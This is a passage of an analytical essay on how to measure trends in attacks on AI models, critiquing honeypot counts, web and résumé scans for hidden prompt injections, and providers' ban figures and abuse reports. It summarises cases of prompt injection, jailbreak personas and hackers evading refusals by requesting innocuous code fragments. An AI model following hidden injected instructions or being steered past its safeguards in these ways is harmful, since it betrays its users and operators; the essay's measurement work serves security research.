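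Weekly counts can mislead when the data cover only part of a week. HoneyLabs' count fell from 67 addresses to 35 and then 27 at the end of May. HoneyLabs attributes this at least partly to its data ending midweek, which would explain the last figure better than the one before it. It also reports a rise from five addresses in the week of 22 February to 72 the week after. But the post elsewhere mentions a 90-day window, and 90 days before its publication on 28 May is 27 February. If the weekly figures come from that window, the first week contains only two days of data, which would account for much of the apparent rise.

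Visibility depends partly on the search engines. If Shodan listed new servers more slowly, visitors who rely on it would arrive later or not at all. Visibility also depends on how many real servers are exposed. If 20 of 10,000 exposed servers are decoys and a thief breaks into 1,000 at random, two of those will be decoys on average. If the number of exposed servers doubles but the number of decoys stays at 20, the average drops to one, even though the thief still breaks into 1,000 servers.

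Attackers can also learn which servers are decoys. In *Ollama Drama*, a survey of open Ollama servers, the search engine company Censys found more than half of them in one Amazon network and suspected that many were honeypots. Some of these machines appeared to run an implausible number of unrelated services, and Censys had already labelled one a honeypot. A thief who uses Censys to find targets could presumably filter out such machines. The decoys would then record fewer visits while real servers received as many as before.

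The published data most obviously violate the assumption that no single visitor dominates. The two addresses in GreyNoise's data averaged about 7,300 sessions a day for eleven days, while all other visitors together averaged more than 100. If the two had stopped, daily sessions would have dropped by about 98%, even if every other visitor had carried on as before. GreyNoise's brief for 2 to 9 March describes a similar drop, in which the dominant operator guessing passwords for remote access to Windows computers "collapsed 99.8%" in a week. A defender can learn something useful about one operator from such a drop, but little about how many others are trying.

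Counting distinct addresses, as HoneyLabs does, limits the influence of one very active machine but can misstate the number of attackers. GreyNoise recorded a second campaign from 62 addresses in 27 countries, and 99% of its attacks had the same technical fingerprint. That could be one group renting 62 machines or many people using the same free tool, and the address count would be 62 in both cases.

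Even if all four assumptions held, the conclusion would apply only to attacks that reach decoys, mostly scanning and access theft. An attempt to jailbreak ChatGPT doesn't pass through a decoy Ollama server, so its probability of detection in the equation for recorded counts is practically zero.

The few exceptions involve attacks on the decoy itself or use of the decoy for other attacks. Zenity Labs' *Bring Your Own Agent* describes three operators who, between March and May 2026, used decoys as the model behind their own hacking tools. One supplied a persona meant to stop the model from refusing, which is close to a jailbreak. Three operators in three months are too few to show whether jailbreaking is becoming more or less common. Wiz found signs of prompts intended to make AI agents run commands on the server, but recorded the resulting activity rather than the prompts.

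### Visitors who may not be attackers

One of the most common prompts in GreyNoise's data was "How many states are there in the United States?", which appeared 27,778 times. Stevens (2026), *How many states are there in the United States?*, reports the same question in a different set of decoy logs. Stevens interprets it as a search for open models, "Not necessarily to exploit them, but to use them." Any working model can answer the question, so a sender who gets a sensible reply knows the server is worth returning to.

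The question is probably the first step in access theft, but its content alone doesn't make it an attack. A filter for harmful prompts would pass it, and a security researcher surveying exposed servers might send the same words. The decisive evidence about the senders came from outside the session. GreyNoise decided that they were professional criminals because the same two addresses had tried to exploit more than 200 other software flaws. Pillar's work supports that judgement for one of the addresses by linking it to the marketplace.

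In GreyNoise's other campaign, the senders tried to trick servers into connecting to outside machines, which looks far more hostile than asking a geography question. GreyNoise nevertheless thought they were probably researchers or bug bounty hunters, because they confirmed their successes with a standard research tool. If GreyNoise is right about who was behind the two campaigns, a rule based on the text or technique of each request would have misclassified both.

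Zenity acknowledges that researchers use the same methods as its visitors, but cites the volume of requests and the fact that threat-tracking services had already flagged nine of the ten busiest addresses as suspicious or malicious. This is weaker evidence than a link to a marketplace, because an address may be flagged just for scanning many servers.

GreyNoise's two-address campaign adds 80,469 attacks to the total if "attack" includes reconnaissance, and close to none if an attack requires an attempt to do something harmful with the model. Either definition is defensible, but switching from the first to the second would look like an enormous decline in attacks.

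An incident that SANS ISC reported on 31 August 2026 is even harder to classify. According to OffSeq's *The Coding-Agent Trap*, someone found a decoy imitating a language-model server and added it to a service offering "free" models. Security Arsenal (2026) says directories listed the decoy under the names of sought-after models. The decoy then received a genuine session from a coding agent, a program that uses a model to write and edit software. The session included the agent's history, the contents of folders on the user's computer and a list of the tools the agent could use.

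The programmer using that agent probably believed that the model was free. Whoever listed the decoy had committed, or tried to commit, access theft. The programmer was closer to being a victim, since a malicious operator in the decoy's place could have read the same files or sent back harmful instructions. But a session counter would count the programmer's visit and the thief's the same way.

This also makes the number of sessions a poor measure of the number of attackers. One person can list a decoy in a directory once and send it thousands of ordinary users. The decoy's traffic soars if the listing becomes popular and collapses if the directory shuts down, but neither change is good evidence of how many people are stealing access. It would be better to count the finding and listing of a server separately from its later use, though someone would have to trace where the visitors came from.

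### What police action against "booters" made measurable

Researchers have used honeypots much more successfully to study denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website or home connection with traffic until it stops working. Websites called booters sell such attacks for a few tens of dollars a month. Many use reflection, in which the attacker sends small requests to other people's servers and forges the victim's address as the sender. The servers then send much larger replies to the victim.

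A reflection honeypot poses as a server that attackers try to use against other people, so it records attacks on those people. Because language-model decoys mostly record visits to themselves, reflection honeypots are much better suited to counting attacks, provided that booters use them as readily as real servers.

In *Booting the Booters*, Collier, Thomas and colleagues (2019) used five years of honeypot data to test whether police action reduced attacks. Their network had a median of 65 machines from 2014 onwards. Throughout the series, they grouped packets aimed at the same victim through the same protocol, ending a group once no honeypot had received any such packets for 15 minutes. They counted a group as an attack if at least one honeypot had received more than five packets, and as a scan otherwise. This rule is crude, but it separates looking for servers from using them, a distinction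 largely missing from the published language-model totals.

Attack records from a booter called Webstresser showed how much the honeypots missed. They captured 97% of the booter's attacks that used three common protocols, but only 33% of all its attacks, mainly because they caught just 9% of those using one popular method. A comparable test for language-model decoys would need the records of a marketplace for stolen model access.

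To estimate the effect of police action, the researchers used an interrupted time series. This method models how a count was changing before an event, projects that pattern forward, and measures the gap between the projection and what happened. They modelled weekly attacks from June 2016 to April 2019, roughly as follows:

- log of expected attacks = baseline + trend × week + month effect + Easter effect + event effects

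The logarithm turns each effect into a percentage change. The trend was 0.010 a week, or growth of about 1%, so attacks that stayed level for ten weeks would end up almost 10% below the projection. The model includes terms for the months and Easter because attacks rise during school holidays, which matters when the police act just before Christmas.

After the FBI announced three arrests and the seizure of 15 booter domains on 19 December 2018, attacks were an estimated 32% below the model's prediction for ten weeks (95% confidence interval 27% to 37%). When HackForums, a large hacking forum, closed its section for booter advertisements in October 2016, attacks fell by 30% for 13 weeks. The seizure of Webstresser produced a 21% drop for only three weeks. Attacks on the Netherlands more than doubled at that time, apparently in revenge against the Dutch police who had led the operation.

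The study's best comparison is between the UK and the US. From late December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency bought Google advertisements warning people in the UK who searched for booters that such attacks were illegal. With both countries' attack counts set to 100 in June 2016, the slope of the US trend rose from 5.3 in 2017 to 6.8 during the campaign, while the UK slope fell from 3.2 to −0.1. A fault in the honeypots or a worldwide change in booters' methods should have affected both countries, so the comparison is much stronger evidence that the advertisements worked than a fall in UK attacks alone would have been.

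The evidence for some of the other events is less convincing. Collier and colleagues first looked for periods when attacks fell significantly below their model's predictions, and then matched those periods to news events. With a dozen or so arrests, sentencings and closures to choose from, some matches could be chance. The sentencing of the people who wrote Mirai, a program used for huge attacks, coincided with a 40% drop, but the researchers concluded that court cases had no consistent effect, partly because the results varied so much between countries. The test would have been stronger if they had fixed the event dates before looking at the attack counts.

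The researchers also used the running totals that about 150 booters displayed on their own websites. Booters have a reason to exaggerate, and the researchers excluded one whose totals were suspiciously round. The weekly totals correlated only moderately with the honeypot counts, at 0.47, but both dropped at the same times after the main police actions. From March 2019, the honeypot counts flattened while the booters' totals kept growing. The researchers believe that booters were moving from reflection to networks of hijacked computers that send traffic directly, which reflection honeypots cannot record. Anyone relying on the honeypots alone could have mistaken this change of method for a lasting reduction in attacks.

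Later operations had weaker effects. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Taking Down Booters*, a post by security researchers at Cambridge, reports that global attack volumes fell by 20–40% after a wave of seizures in December 2022 but recovered in about six weeks. A yearly total would have hidden this drop almost completely. A second wave of seizures in May 2023 had almost no measurable effect.

### When good observatories disagree

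Even long-running honeypot networks can show trends that differ in direction. *The Age of DDoScovery* (Hiesgen, Nawrocki et al., 2024) compared ten datasets on denial-of-service attacks from 2019 to mid-2023. The data came from honeypots, companies that block attacks, an internet exchange, and network telescopes, which monitor unused addresses for stray traffic. To make the datasets comparable without revealing confidential totals, the researchers divided each dataset's weekly counts by its median weekly count over the first 15 weeks.

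All five long series on reflection attacks rose in 2020 and fell in 2021, which is fairly strong evidence that the real number of attacks did too. In 2022, three kept falling and two were flatter. For direct attacks, four of the five series rose over the whole period, while the fifth, from the company Akamai, declined slightly. Akamai's data covered only customers who could reroute their traffic through its network, which might explain the difference.

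Individual observations overlapped less than the broad trends might suggest. Two honeypot networks and two telescopes recorded about 28 million combinations of victim and date, and only 0.55% appeared in all four sources. This is partly because honeypots and telescopes detect different types of attack. But even the two honeypot networks, AmpPot and Hopscotch, each missed more than two-fifths of the targets the other recorded.

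Companies' published reports were less consistent than the data. Hiesgen and colleagues read 24 of them, mostly covering 2022. Two reported an increase in reflection attacks and three reported a decrease. The researchers complain that some companies picked numbers to convince readers that attacks were growing, and were less clear when their data suggested otherwise. Most also left out the growth in their customers or traffic, so readers couldn't tell whether the rate of attacks had changed. The companies that publish language-model honeypot counts also sell security products, and have a similar incentive to show that attacks are growing.

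In 2023, AmpPot and Hopscotch showed opposite trends in reflection attacks. AmpPot and the other three long series recorded a rise, while Hopscotch recorded only a short peak early in the year. Collier and colleagues had been able to do their study because Hopscotch had a long record and a consistent counting rule, but a researcher who relied on it alone in 2023 would have missed the rise.

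## Counting hidden instructions in web pages and résumés

Honeypots record visitors, so they miss anyone who writes instructions into a web page or résumé and waits for a model to read them. But the text stays where its author put it, and researchers can search for it. Such a search measures prevalence, the amount present at one time, rather than incidence, the amount that people newly add over some period. When additions and removals balance, the two are related by

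- prevalence = incidence × average time that each instance stays up

Suppose attackers add 100 hidden instructions to websites each month, and each stays up for ten months on average. A scan of the whole web would find about 1,000. If site owners started deleting them after five months, a scan would eventually find only about 500, even though attackers were still adding 100 a month. A company whose assistant browses the web cares mostly about prevalence, the number present at one time, because it affects how often the assistant comes across an injection. Incidence, the number added each month, is better evidence of whether attackers are giving up.

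### Searching a billion pages

Khodayari and colleagues searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, an archive that copies billions of public web pages each month. They collected typical injection phrases from research papers, blog posts and industry reports, and swapped in synonyms to produce 3,963 search phrases. They found 27,860 matches in 1.2 billion web addresses.

More than half of these were false alarms, such as tutorials and news articles about prompt injection. To remove them, the researchers grouped matches that shared the same phrase, surrounding text and position on the page, and two reviewers then judged the matches by group or individually. However, they counted every match in an HTTP header (information that a server sends with a page but browsers don't display) as real, reasoning that such phrases have no ordinary use there.

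This left 12,075 instances on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million. The pages came from only 285 hosts (roughly, websites). The researchers then searched Censys and Shodan for the same phrases, which brought the total to 15,387 instances. Both can find servers that no web page links to, but they returned only matches, so there is no denominator for a rate. The researchers sensibly used Common Crawl alone to estimate prevalence.

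Many of the instances are the site owners' defences described earlier. The largest group, with 8,469 instances, consists of instructions to output garbage such as random numbers, which could be pranks or another way to annoy scrapers. Only 13 instances are attempts to extract secrets, and 157 are attempts to make the model run commands, such as deleting files. If site owners got a reliable way to keep AI crawlers out, the total could fall sharply even if no one stopped trying to steal data.

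Counting hidden instructions also doesn't measure how many attacks succeed. Khodayari and colleagues had 13 models summarise pages containing 100 of the injections, with each page in four formats. The models followed the hidden instruction in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. The rate was highest, at 3.9%, when the researchers stripped the page to plain text.

### Instances, pages or hosts

The 15,387 instances follow 363 templates, and 54 of those account for 95% of the instances. Because of this repetition, the trend can depend on what is counted. The table below shows how the combined totals for two templates described earlier, the request for a story (1,463 pages on two hosts) and the request to repeat a fixed phrase (1,019 pages on 1,018 hosts), would change in three hypothetical scenarios, assuming that a host that deletes one template has no others.

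| What happens before the next scan | Instances | Pages | Hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two hosts delete the story request | −9.5% | −12.5% | −0.1% |
| All 1,018 hosts delete the fixed-phrase request | −6.6% | −8.7% | −49.9% |
| Two hosts delete the story request, and 200 new hosts add one instance each | −8.2% | −10.8% | +9.7% |

In the last row, one analyst could truthfully report a decline of about a tenth and another a rise of about a tenth.

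Changing the data source affects the units just as unevenly. Adding Censys and Shodan raised the number of instances by 27% but multiplied the number of hosts by seven, from 285 to 2,042. A team that used only Common Crawl one year and all three sources the next would find a large increase in hosts even if attackers' behavior had not changed.

Khodayari and colleagues suggest choosing the unit according to who wrote the text. A site owner can put an instruction on every page by changing one setting, so counting hosts makes more sense. On a job board or marketplace, different people write different pages, so counting pages is more informative. In the Common Crawl data, site owners wrote 81% of instances, on 179 hosts. Listings and similar contributions appeared on 2,058 pages across 25 hosts, and comments on another 127 pages. Counting one author per host for the owners and one per page for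 everyone else gives about 2,400 authors. That is probably too high, because one seller can post hundreds of listings.

Even hosts may not be independent of each other. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that the security company Forcepoint found the same templates on several domains and took this as a sign of "organized tooling". People copying from the same blog post could produce the same pattern, and so could shared software. Common Crawl's *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* covers 584,107 copies of llms.txt, a file in which a website can give information to AI systems. A plugin had produced two-thirds of the files, and a few of the files contained prompt injections. If the developer of a popular plugin added an instruction to the default file, that one decision could put an injection on a very large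 number of hosts.

### Why one sample can suggest both growth and decline

Khodayari and colleagues looked up older copies of the 9,676 pages in the Internet Archive to see how long injections last. The third column of the table gives the share of those copies that already contained an injection. The last column comes from a simple model in which 3.5% of the pages with injections lose them each month and the same number of other pages gain one, so the total stays constant.

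| Date | Archived copies found | Share with an injection | Share if the total never changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 8,620 | 65.8% | 65% |
| April 2025 | 8,896 | 77.3% | 81% |
| July 2025 | 9,236 | 93.1% | 90% |
| October 2025 | Starting sample | 100% | 100% |
| January 2026 | Not measured this way | Not measured this way | 90% |

The third column looks like rapid growth. In January 2026, the researchers loaded live pages to check the 4,608 instances found in HTML elements, rather than in places such as headers or comments. About 34% were gone, which suggests a rapid decline.

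Both patterns can arise just from choosing the sample in October 2025. Pages were included only if they had an injection that month, so the share with one is 100% then and lower at any other date if pages added or removed injections in between. The sample omits pages that had an injection in 2024 and deleted it the following spring, and pages that gained one in December 2025. This survivorship bias makes the count peak at whatever date the researchers choose.

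The model with no growth comes within four percentage points of each earlier figure, but that doesn't show that the total was constant. The archived copies show how many of October's pages had an injection earlier, but not how many other pages did. The same 65.8% would mean that the total grew by 52% in a year if nobody had deleted an injection, but the total could have shrunk if sites had deleted many.

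The 34% loss is much larger than the 10% in the model, but the figures cover different things. The archive check included injections in headers, which an owner might set once and forget, while the January check covered only HTML elements and included instances found through Censys and Shodan. Some of the missing instances were in job listings or similar pages that had expired.

About 11% of the pages had no archived copy from October 2024, in some cases probably because they didn't exist yet, so the 66% figure is somewhat uncertain. It would fall to 59% if none of those pages had an injection at that time and rise to 70% if all of them did.

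A scan at a single point in time overrepresents injections that last, so Khodayari and colleagues' conclusion that injections are highly durable is true of the ones they found but may not be true of injections in general. Suppose people add 100 injections a month that stay up for one month and ten that stay up for 20 months. A scan would find about 100 short-lived injections and 200 long-lived ones. Two-thirds of the injections in the scan would be long-lived, even though 91% of those that people add disappear within a month.

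Repeated independent samples would fix most of this. Researchers would search the October 2024 edition of Common Crawl from scratch, using the same phrases and rules, and compare the results with those from October 2025. The older sample would include pages that later deleted their injections. Following individual pages from one edition to the next would separate additions from removals and give an estimate of incidence. This work would take a lot of computing, since collecting the data for the original study took about four weeks on 50 parallel workers.

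Even then, the archive's coverage could change. Common Crawl skips sites whose owners opt out of crawling, and the owners most annoyed with AI companies may be the most likely to opt out. If more of them did, their injections would disappear from the archive but stay online. A site can also show instructions only to AI agents. *Prompt injection in HTTP headers* (Andrews, 2026) found 139 sites in part of the September 2026 crawl that sent a header recording whether they had classified the visitor as an AI bot, and 136 of them had.

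### Google's 32% rise

The closest thing to repeated samples so far is Google's work, published in April 2026. Google searched several editions of Common Crawl for known patterns, had its Gemini model judge the intent of each match, and had people review the results. The malicious category, which covers data theft and destruction, grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

Google gives no count for either month. If there were 25 malicious injections in November, a 32% rise means eight more, which could easily be chance. If there were 2,500, it means 800 more, far too many for chance unless they all came from a few sites.

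The closest categories in Khodayari and colleagues' data suggest that the base was small. Attempts to extract secrets or run commands made up at most 170 of their instances, on at most 34 hosts, and a 32% rise from 34 hosts would add about 11. This is only a rough guide because Google searched different data with different rules, but Google also describes the data-theft group as "a small number" of injections.

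It is also unclear whether Google adjusted for the size of the archive, which it says has 2–3 billion pages per edition. If one edition had 2.2 billion pages and a later one had 2.9 billion, the count would rise by 32% even if the rate stayed the same.

News outlets described the figure less precisely as they repeated it. SecurityWeek called it an increase in "malicious prompt injection attempts", but Google counted text in an archive. An injection that someone wrote in 2023 and forgot about would be in both counts. Even if the rise was real, it could have happened because people removed old injections more slowly.

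Andrews's scan is more recent, but it doesn't extend the series. It covered 217 million responses, a tenth of the September 2026 crawl, and looked only at headers. Andrews found 7,959 sites with headers aimed at AI systems. Nearly all of these pointed to another resource. Only 30 sites sent injections, 22 of which were pranks. Khodayari and colleagues had found header injections on about 1,650 hosts, so comparing the two counts without accounting for differences between the scans would show a 98% fall in less than a year.

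Most of those 1,650 hosts must have come from Censys and Shodan, because Common Crawl contributed only 285 hosts for all types of injection. Scaling up Andrews's figure to allow for the smaller sample wouldn't make it comparable either, because a host with thousands of infected pages would turn up in almost any sample, while one with a single infected page would usually be missed.

None of these scans covers much social media, because Common Crawl leaves out most of it. Google said it would cover social media in a separate study, which doesn't seem to have appeared yet. If attackers moved their injections from blogs to social networks, counts from Common Crawl would fall.

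### Hidden text in résumés

Job applicants have a reason to mislead a model that screens résumés. Résumés also arrive on known dates, so counting hidden instructions in them by date comes closer to measuring incidence than scanning the web does. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, searched 196,682 résumés from the recruitment software company hireEZ. Of these, 113,405 came from employers' applicant-tracking systems between July 2019 and December 2025, and 83,277 came from a candidate-matching product between July 2024 and November 2025.

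Their detector first uses simple rules to find text that a person could hardly see, such as text that is tiny or almost the same colour as the background. A language model then classifies the text as an attempt to manipulate screening or a formatting accident. The detector flagged 2,030 résumés, or about 1%.

To check their main detector, the researchers built a second one that compares an image of each page with the text that software extracts from the file. They ran both on 62,029 résumés and reviewed samples by hand. They estimate that 86% of the main detector's flags are correct. They describe the 1% figure as a lower bound because the detector probably misses some injections, but removing only the false alarms would lower it to about 0.9%.

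The number of missed injections is much less certain. The researchers read 100 résumés that both detectors had cleared and found no injections. At the 95% confidence level, that result is compatible with almost 3% of cleared résumés containing one. Among the roughly 61,000 cleared résumés, that would be about 1,800 missed injections, compared with the 700 or so that the detectors found. The true prevalence could therefore be as high as 4%.

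| Period | Flagged in applicant-tracking systems | Flagged in the candidate-matching product |
|---|---|---|
| July 2019 to December 2023 | 0.6–0.8% per half-year | No data |
| 2024 | About 1.2% | About 1.5% at the start, in July |
| Late 2025 | 0.67% | About 1.0% |

According to the paper's abstract, prevalence "has increased noticeably over the past one to two years". But in the paper's figures, the share of résumés with hidden text rose sharply in 2024 and then fell. By late 2025, the share in the tracking systems was back within its 2019–2023 range. In the matching product, the estimated number of such résumés kept growing even as their share fell from 1.5% to 1.0%, so the total number of résumés there must have grown by more than half.

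*ResumeShield* (2026), a later paper on résumé screening, cites the study as finding an increase. A reader of either paper could miss that the share in the tracking systems nearly halved after 2024.

False alarms probably make that fall look slightly smaller than it was. The detector wrongly flagged about 0.18% of harmless résumés in the validation data. If it did so at the same rate throughout the tracking-system data, removing those false alarms would change the fall from 44% to about 52%. Zhang and colleagues suspect that applicants became more cautious as employers learned about the trick. That is plausible, but they didn't test it, and a change in which employers' résumés reached hireEZ might also explain some of the fall.

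Most of these cases also may not be attacks on language models. More than 90% contain no instructions, only hidden professional content such as lists of skills. Applicants were already hiding such content in 2019 to fool keyword searches. If an injection has to contain instructions, the count drops from 2,030 to about 140, or 0.07% of résumés.

The paper gives no yearly figures for hidden instructions. They made up 4.3% of the flagged résumés in the tracking systems and 9.5% in the more recent matching data, and the researchers see this as a sign of potential growth. The comparison is weak because the two datasets come from different products. Still, hidden instructions could have become more common even while the total fell, if enough applicants stopped hiding keywords.

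### How a fixed phrase list drifts towards decline

Zhang and colleagues also tried three general-purpose injection detectors on 10,000 résumés, 100 of which had hidden text. Two of the detectors, which look for typical injection wording, caught seven and five of the 100. The third caught 87 but also flagged nearly every harmless résumé. If applicants switched from hidden instructions to hidden keywords, a count based on either of the first two detectors would fall sharply, even if just as many applicants were cheating.

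Web scans that search for set phrases have the same weakness. In Khodayari and colleagues' data, 99% of injections tell the model to abandon its current task. That figure must partly reflect the search, since many of the phrases they searched for were variations on that command, but the researchers present it as a finding about how people write injections. They acknowledge that their list may miss injections that are subtle, disguised, new or not in English.

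A list like this comes from published examples, so it covers wording that was known when it was compiled. As people try new wording, the list matches a smaller share of what they write, and jailbreak detectors become outdated in the same way. Suppose the number of injections on the web stays at 10,000 and a new list matches 80% of them. If new wording replaces 15% of the matching injections each year, the scan finds 8,000, then 6,800, then 5,780. The count falls 28% in two years even though the number of injections has not changed.

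Counting matches to a list of known phrases mostly biases the trend downward, because the list can't include phrases that nobody has used yet. Adding new phrases to the list creates an artificial rise.

Web archives, unlike honeypots, offer a partial solution. Researchers can search every old edition again with the updated list, so that all the counts use the same phrases. The count for the newest edition will still be too low, because some of the wording in it won't be widely known for another year or two. A small fall at the end of the series is therefore weak evidence of a decline, and researchers should expect to revise the latest count upwards.

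It would help if people read a sample that wasn't found by searching for attack phrases. Reading random web pages would be impractical because only about eight in a million contain a known injection. Andrews narrowed the search to headers that seemed to be written for an AI system, whatever they said, and found fewer than 10,000 sites, including 1,709 where the match had nothing to do with AI. A few people could read a fair sample of those sites every year and measure how many injections the phrase list had missed.

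## What providers' ban figures and abuse reports show

Decoys and web scans miss nearly everything that people type into commercial chatbots. The companies that run the chatbots hold those conversations, and some publish part of what they find. Anthropic, which makes Claude, reports how many accounts it has banned. Anthropic and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, both describe selected cases of abuse. These figures and cases depend heavily on what each company looked for and how it chose to respond, so neither is a count of attacks.

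### Violations, attacks and bans

A policy violation is any use of a model that breaks the provider's rules. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, for example, applies to everyone who submits inputs to its products, including people who use Claude through another company's app. An attack, such as a jailbreak, is an attempt to get around safeguards. An enforcement action is the provider's response to a violation it has found, such as a warning, suspension or ban.

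Many violations involve no attack on the safeguards. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes scammers who posed as lawyers and offered to recover money people had lost in earlier scams. They mostly used ChatGPT to translate messages, which it will do for anyone. The October edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that the company's models refused openly malicious requests from hackers. The hackers then asked for innocuous-looking pieces of code instead, and probably put them together elsewhere.

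Attacks can also happen without leading to a ban. Someone who tries an old jailbreak out of curiosity may get a refusal and face no further action. Someone who hides instructions in a web page may not have an account to ban. When attackers steal access, the account they use belongs to the victim. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who stole API keys, the passwords that a company's software uses to reach a model, and used one of them for about three weeks to attack other organisations. If the provider closed such an account, its ban count would rise by one, but the banned customer would be the victim.

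What a ban count measures is enforcement:

- accounts banned = people who break the rules × accounts per person × share of those accounts that the provider bans + mistaken bans

Ban figures don't measure the number of attempts, because each account adds at most one ban whether its user tries one jailbreak or a thousand.

### Anthropic's half-yearly figures

Anthropic has published its ban count for four half-year periods. Anthropic (2025) gives the earliest figure, for the second half of 2024.

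| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Appeals per 100 bans | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July to December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3 | 4% |
| January to June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1 | 3% |
| July to December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6 | 3% |
| January to June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5 | 11% |

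Anthropic's second figure, published in August 2025, was more than a third lower than its first, which could have suggested that abuse of Claude had fallen. The next count was twice as high, and the one after that was nearly eight times higher again. Anthropic doesn't break down any of these totals by reason.

Some of the rise in late 2025 may have come from Anthropic banning people for more reasons. In August, as in February, Anthropic (2025) said it might act against users who had violated its Usage Policy. In January, Anthropic (2026) added violations of its terms of service and its supported countries policy. Between August and January, it had updated its restrictions on unsupported countries. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) says companies from places such as China were still getting access, for example through subsidiaries in other countries.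 An employee of such a company who used Claude only to format spreadsheets could be banned without having attacked anything.

Alternatively, the new wording may just describe more fully what Anthropic was already doing, in which case it explains none of the rise. The wording alone can't explain the jump to 11.4 million, because Anthropic (2026) listed the same grounds in July as in January, though the company could have started to enforce them more strictly.

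The grounds for bans have kept changing since then. In October 2026, *AI Giant Bans Users Who Bully Its Chatbot* (Kimmins, 2026) reported on a new usage policy aimed at people who repeatedly abuse Claude. The same month, Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) covered complaints from people who said they had lost their accounts after proving their identity with Russian documents. Both kinds of ban would add to the count for the second half of 2026, even if nobody attempted another jailbreak.

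Anthropic reported 613 pieces of content to NCMEC, the US clearing house for reports of child sexual abuse material, in the first half of 2025 and 5,005 in the second half. By then, it had added classifiers to its matching against known images. The figure of 15,079 for the first half of 2026 isn't comparable with the earlier ones because it counts reports instead of pieces of content.

### Why bans could rise eightfold

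At least six things could explain the increase from 1.45 million bans to 11.4 million. Anthropic could test each explanation with data it probably has or could collect.

| Possible explanation | What would test it |
|---|---|
| More people use Claude | Bans per million active accounts |
| A larger share of users break the rules | Violations in a random sample of conversations |
| Anthropic catches more of the violations | The old detectors, run on the new traffic |
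| Anthropic bans people for more reasons | Bans broken down by reason |
| The same people open more accounts | An estimate of how many people or groups are behind the bans |
| Anthropic makes more mistakes | A second review of a random sample of bans |

Several explanations could together account for the jump, because their effects multiply. If the number of users doubled, each rule-breaker opened twice as many accounts, and Anthropic caught twice the share of those accounts, bans would rise eightfold even if the share of users who break the rules stayed the same.

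According to Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026), the company can run many classifiers at once, each a version of Claude that looks for one type of harm, so bans could jump whenever it adds a classifier.

Some people open new accounts after being banned. The June edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes an operation in the Philippines that used ChatGPT to mass-produce political comments. OpenAI believes the people behind the operation tried several times to return after the company banned their first accounts.

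Faster enforcement can make this effect much larger. A spammer may open a new account whenever the provider bans the old one. If the provider takes a month to find each account, it bans the spammer six times in half a year, compared with about 180 times if it takes a day. The ban count is 30 times as high with faster enforcement, even though there is still only one spammer, who probably gets much less done.

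Successful appeals rose 25-fold, from 1,700 to 42,000 in the first half of 2026, while bans rose eightfold. The appeals give a rough idea of how many bans were mistakes. If every wrongly banned user appealed and won, Anthropic made 42,000 mistakes in that half-year. If the users who appealed were typical of everyone it banned, it made about 1.2 million, or 11% of the total. Wrongly banned users are probably more likely to appeal than guilty ones, so the real number is probably between these two, provided that reviewers usually decide correctly.

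Even 1.2 million mistaken bans would explain little of the jump, because 10.2 million correct bans would remain, compared with 1.4 million in the previous half-year on the same assumption. The higher success rate could have other causes, such as more lenient reviewers or a backlog of appeals from 2025.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026) reports that Anthropic, in its filing to sell shares to the public, estimated that 5% to 7% of its revenue for the first nine months of 2026 came from customers who break its rules. Unlike the ban count, this figure has a denominator. But it includes only violations that Anthropic has found, and a single large customer can affect it more than thousands of people who pay little or nothing.

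In the filing, Anthropic also says that it expanded its detection in August and September 2026 and expects the share of revenue to shrink. That could happen even if the number of violators didn't fall, because each one adds revenue only until Anthropic cuts off access. If a violator spends $100 a day and Anthropic finds the account after ten days instead of 30, revenue from that violator drops from $3,000 to $1,000. Faster detection would probably also raise the ban count. Readers could then infer from the revenue share that abuse was falling, or from the ban count that it was rising, when only the speed of detection had changed.

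### Why the number of published cases is not a rate

OpenAI's threat reports contained ten case studies in June 2025, seven in October and seven in February 2026. The June report covered three months and the other two about four months each, so the number of case studies per month fell by almost half.

That would be a poor reason to think abuse had declined, because a "case" is just a chapter of a report. One chapter in October covers several scam operations. One in February starts from a single ChatGPT account linked to Chinese law enforcement and describes a propaganda effort with at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake social media accounts. OpenAI also gives a running total of more than 40 networks disrupted and reported since February 2024, but that figure can't show a decline because it can only go up.

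The number of published cases also depends on how companies find and choose them. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* says its team gets leads from detection tools, enforcement staff, outside partners and public sources. Investigators work out what the person was doing and, where possible, who it was. They ban the accounts and share their findings "when relevant". Hiring more investigators or getting a good tip from another company could therefore increase the number of published cases even if the number of attackers stayed the same.

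Anthropic says its September 2026 report covers the most notable and novel activity it has found, and that these cases "aren't typical misuse". Choosing cases for their novelty can hide a growing problem, because a method stops being novel once it becomes common. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a suspected state-sponsored group had used Claude to carry out attacks with little human involvement. By September 2026, it had seen the same method in every class of attacker it investigated. If Anthropic later decides that such attacks are no longer worth reporting, its reports will omit them when they are most frequent.

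The same report states that only one of its cases, an attempt to copy a model's abilities by training on its output, involved Anthropic's most capable models, Claude Fable and Claude Mythos. Anthropic attributes this to the extra safeguards on those models. That may well be right, but to judge it, readers would need to know what share of Claude's use went through Fable and Mythos. If those models handled 2% of all use and the report had 50 cases, we would expect one case even if the extra safeguards had no effect.

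OpenAI's October 2025 report comes closer to giving a rate, estimating that people use ChatGPT to identify scams "up to three times more often" than to carry them out. The summary doesn't give the method behind this estimate or the number of conversations examined. Scam-spotting is also much easier to count, because someone who asks whether a message is a scam reveals their purpose, while a scammer who wants a message translated has no reason to. If OpenAI's method misses a larger share of scammers than of scam-spotters, the true ratio is lower than its estimate.

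### The 832 banned accounts

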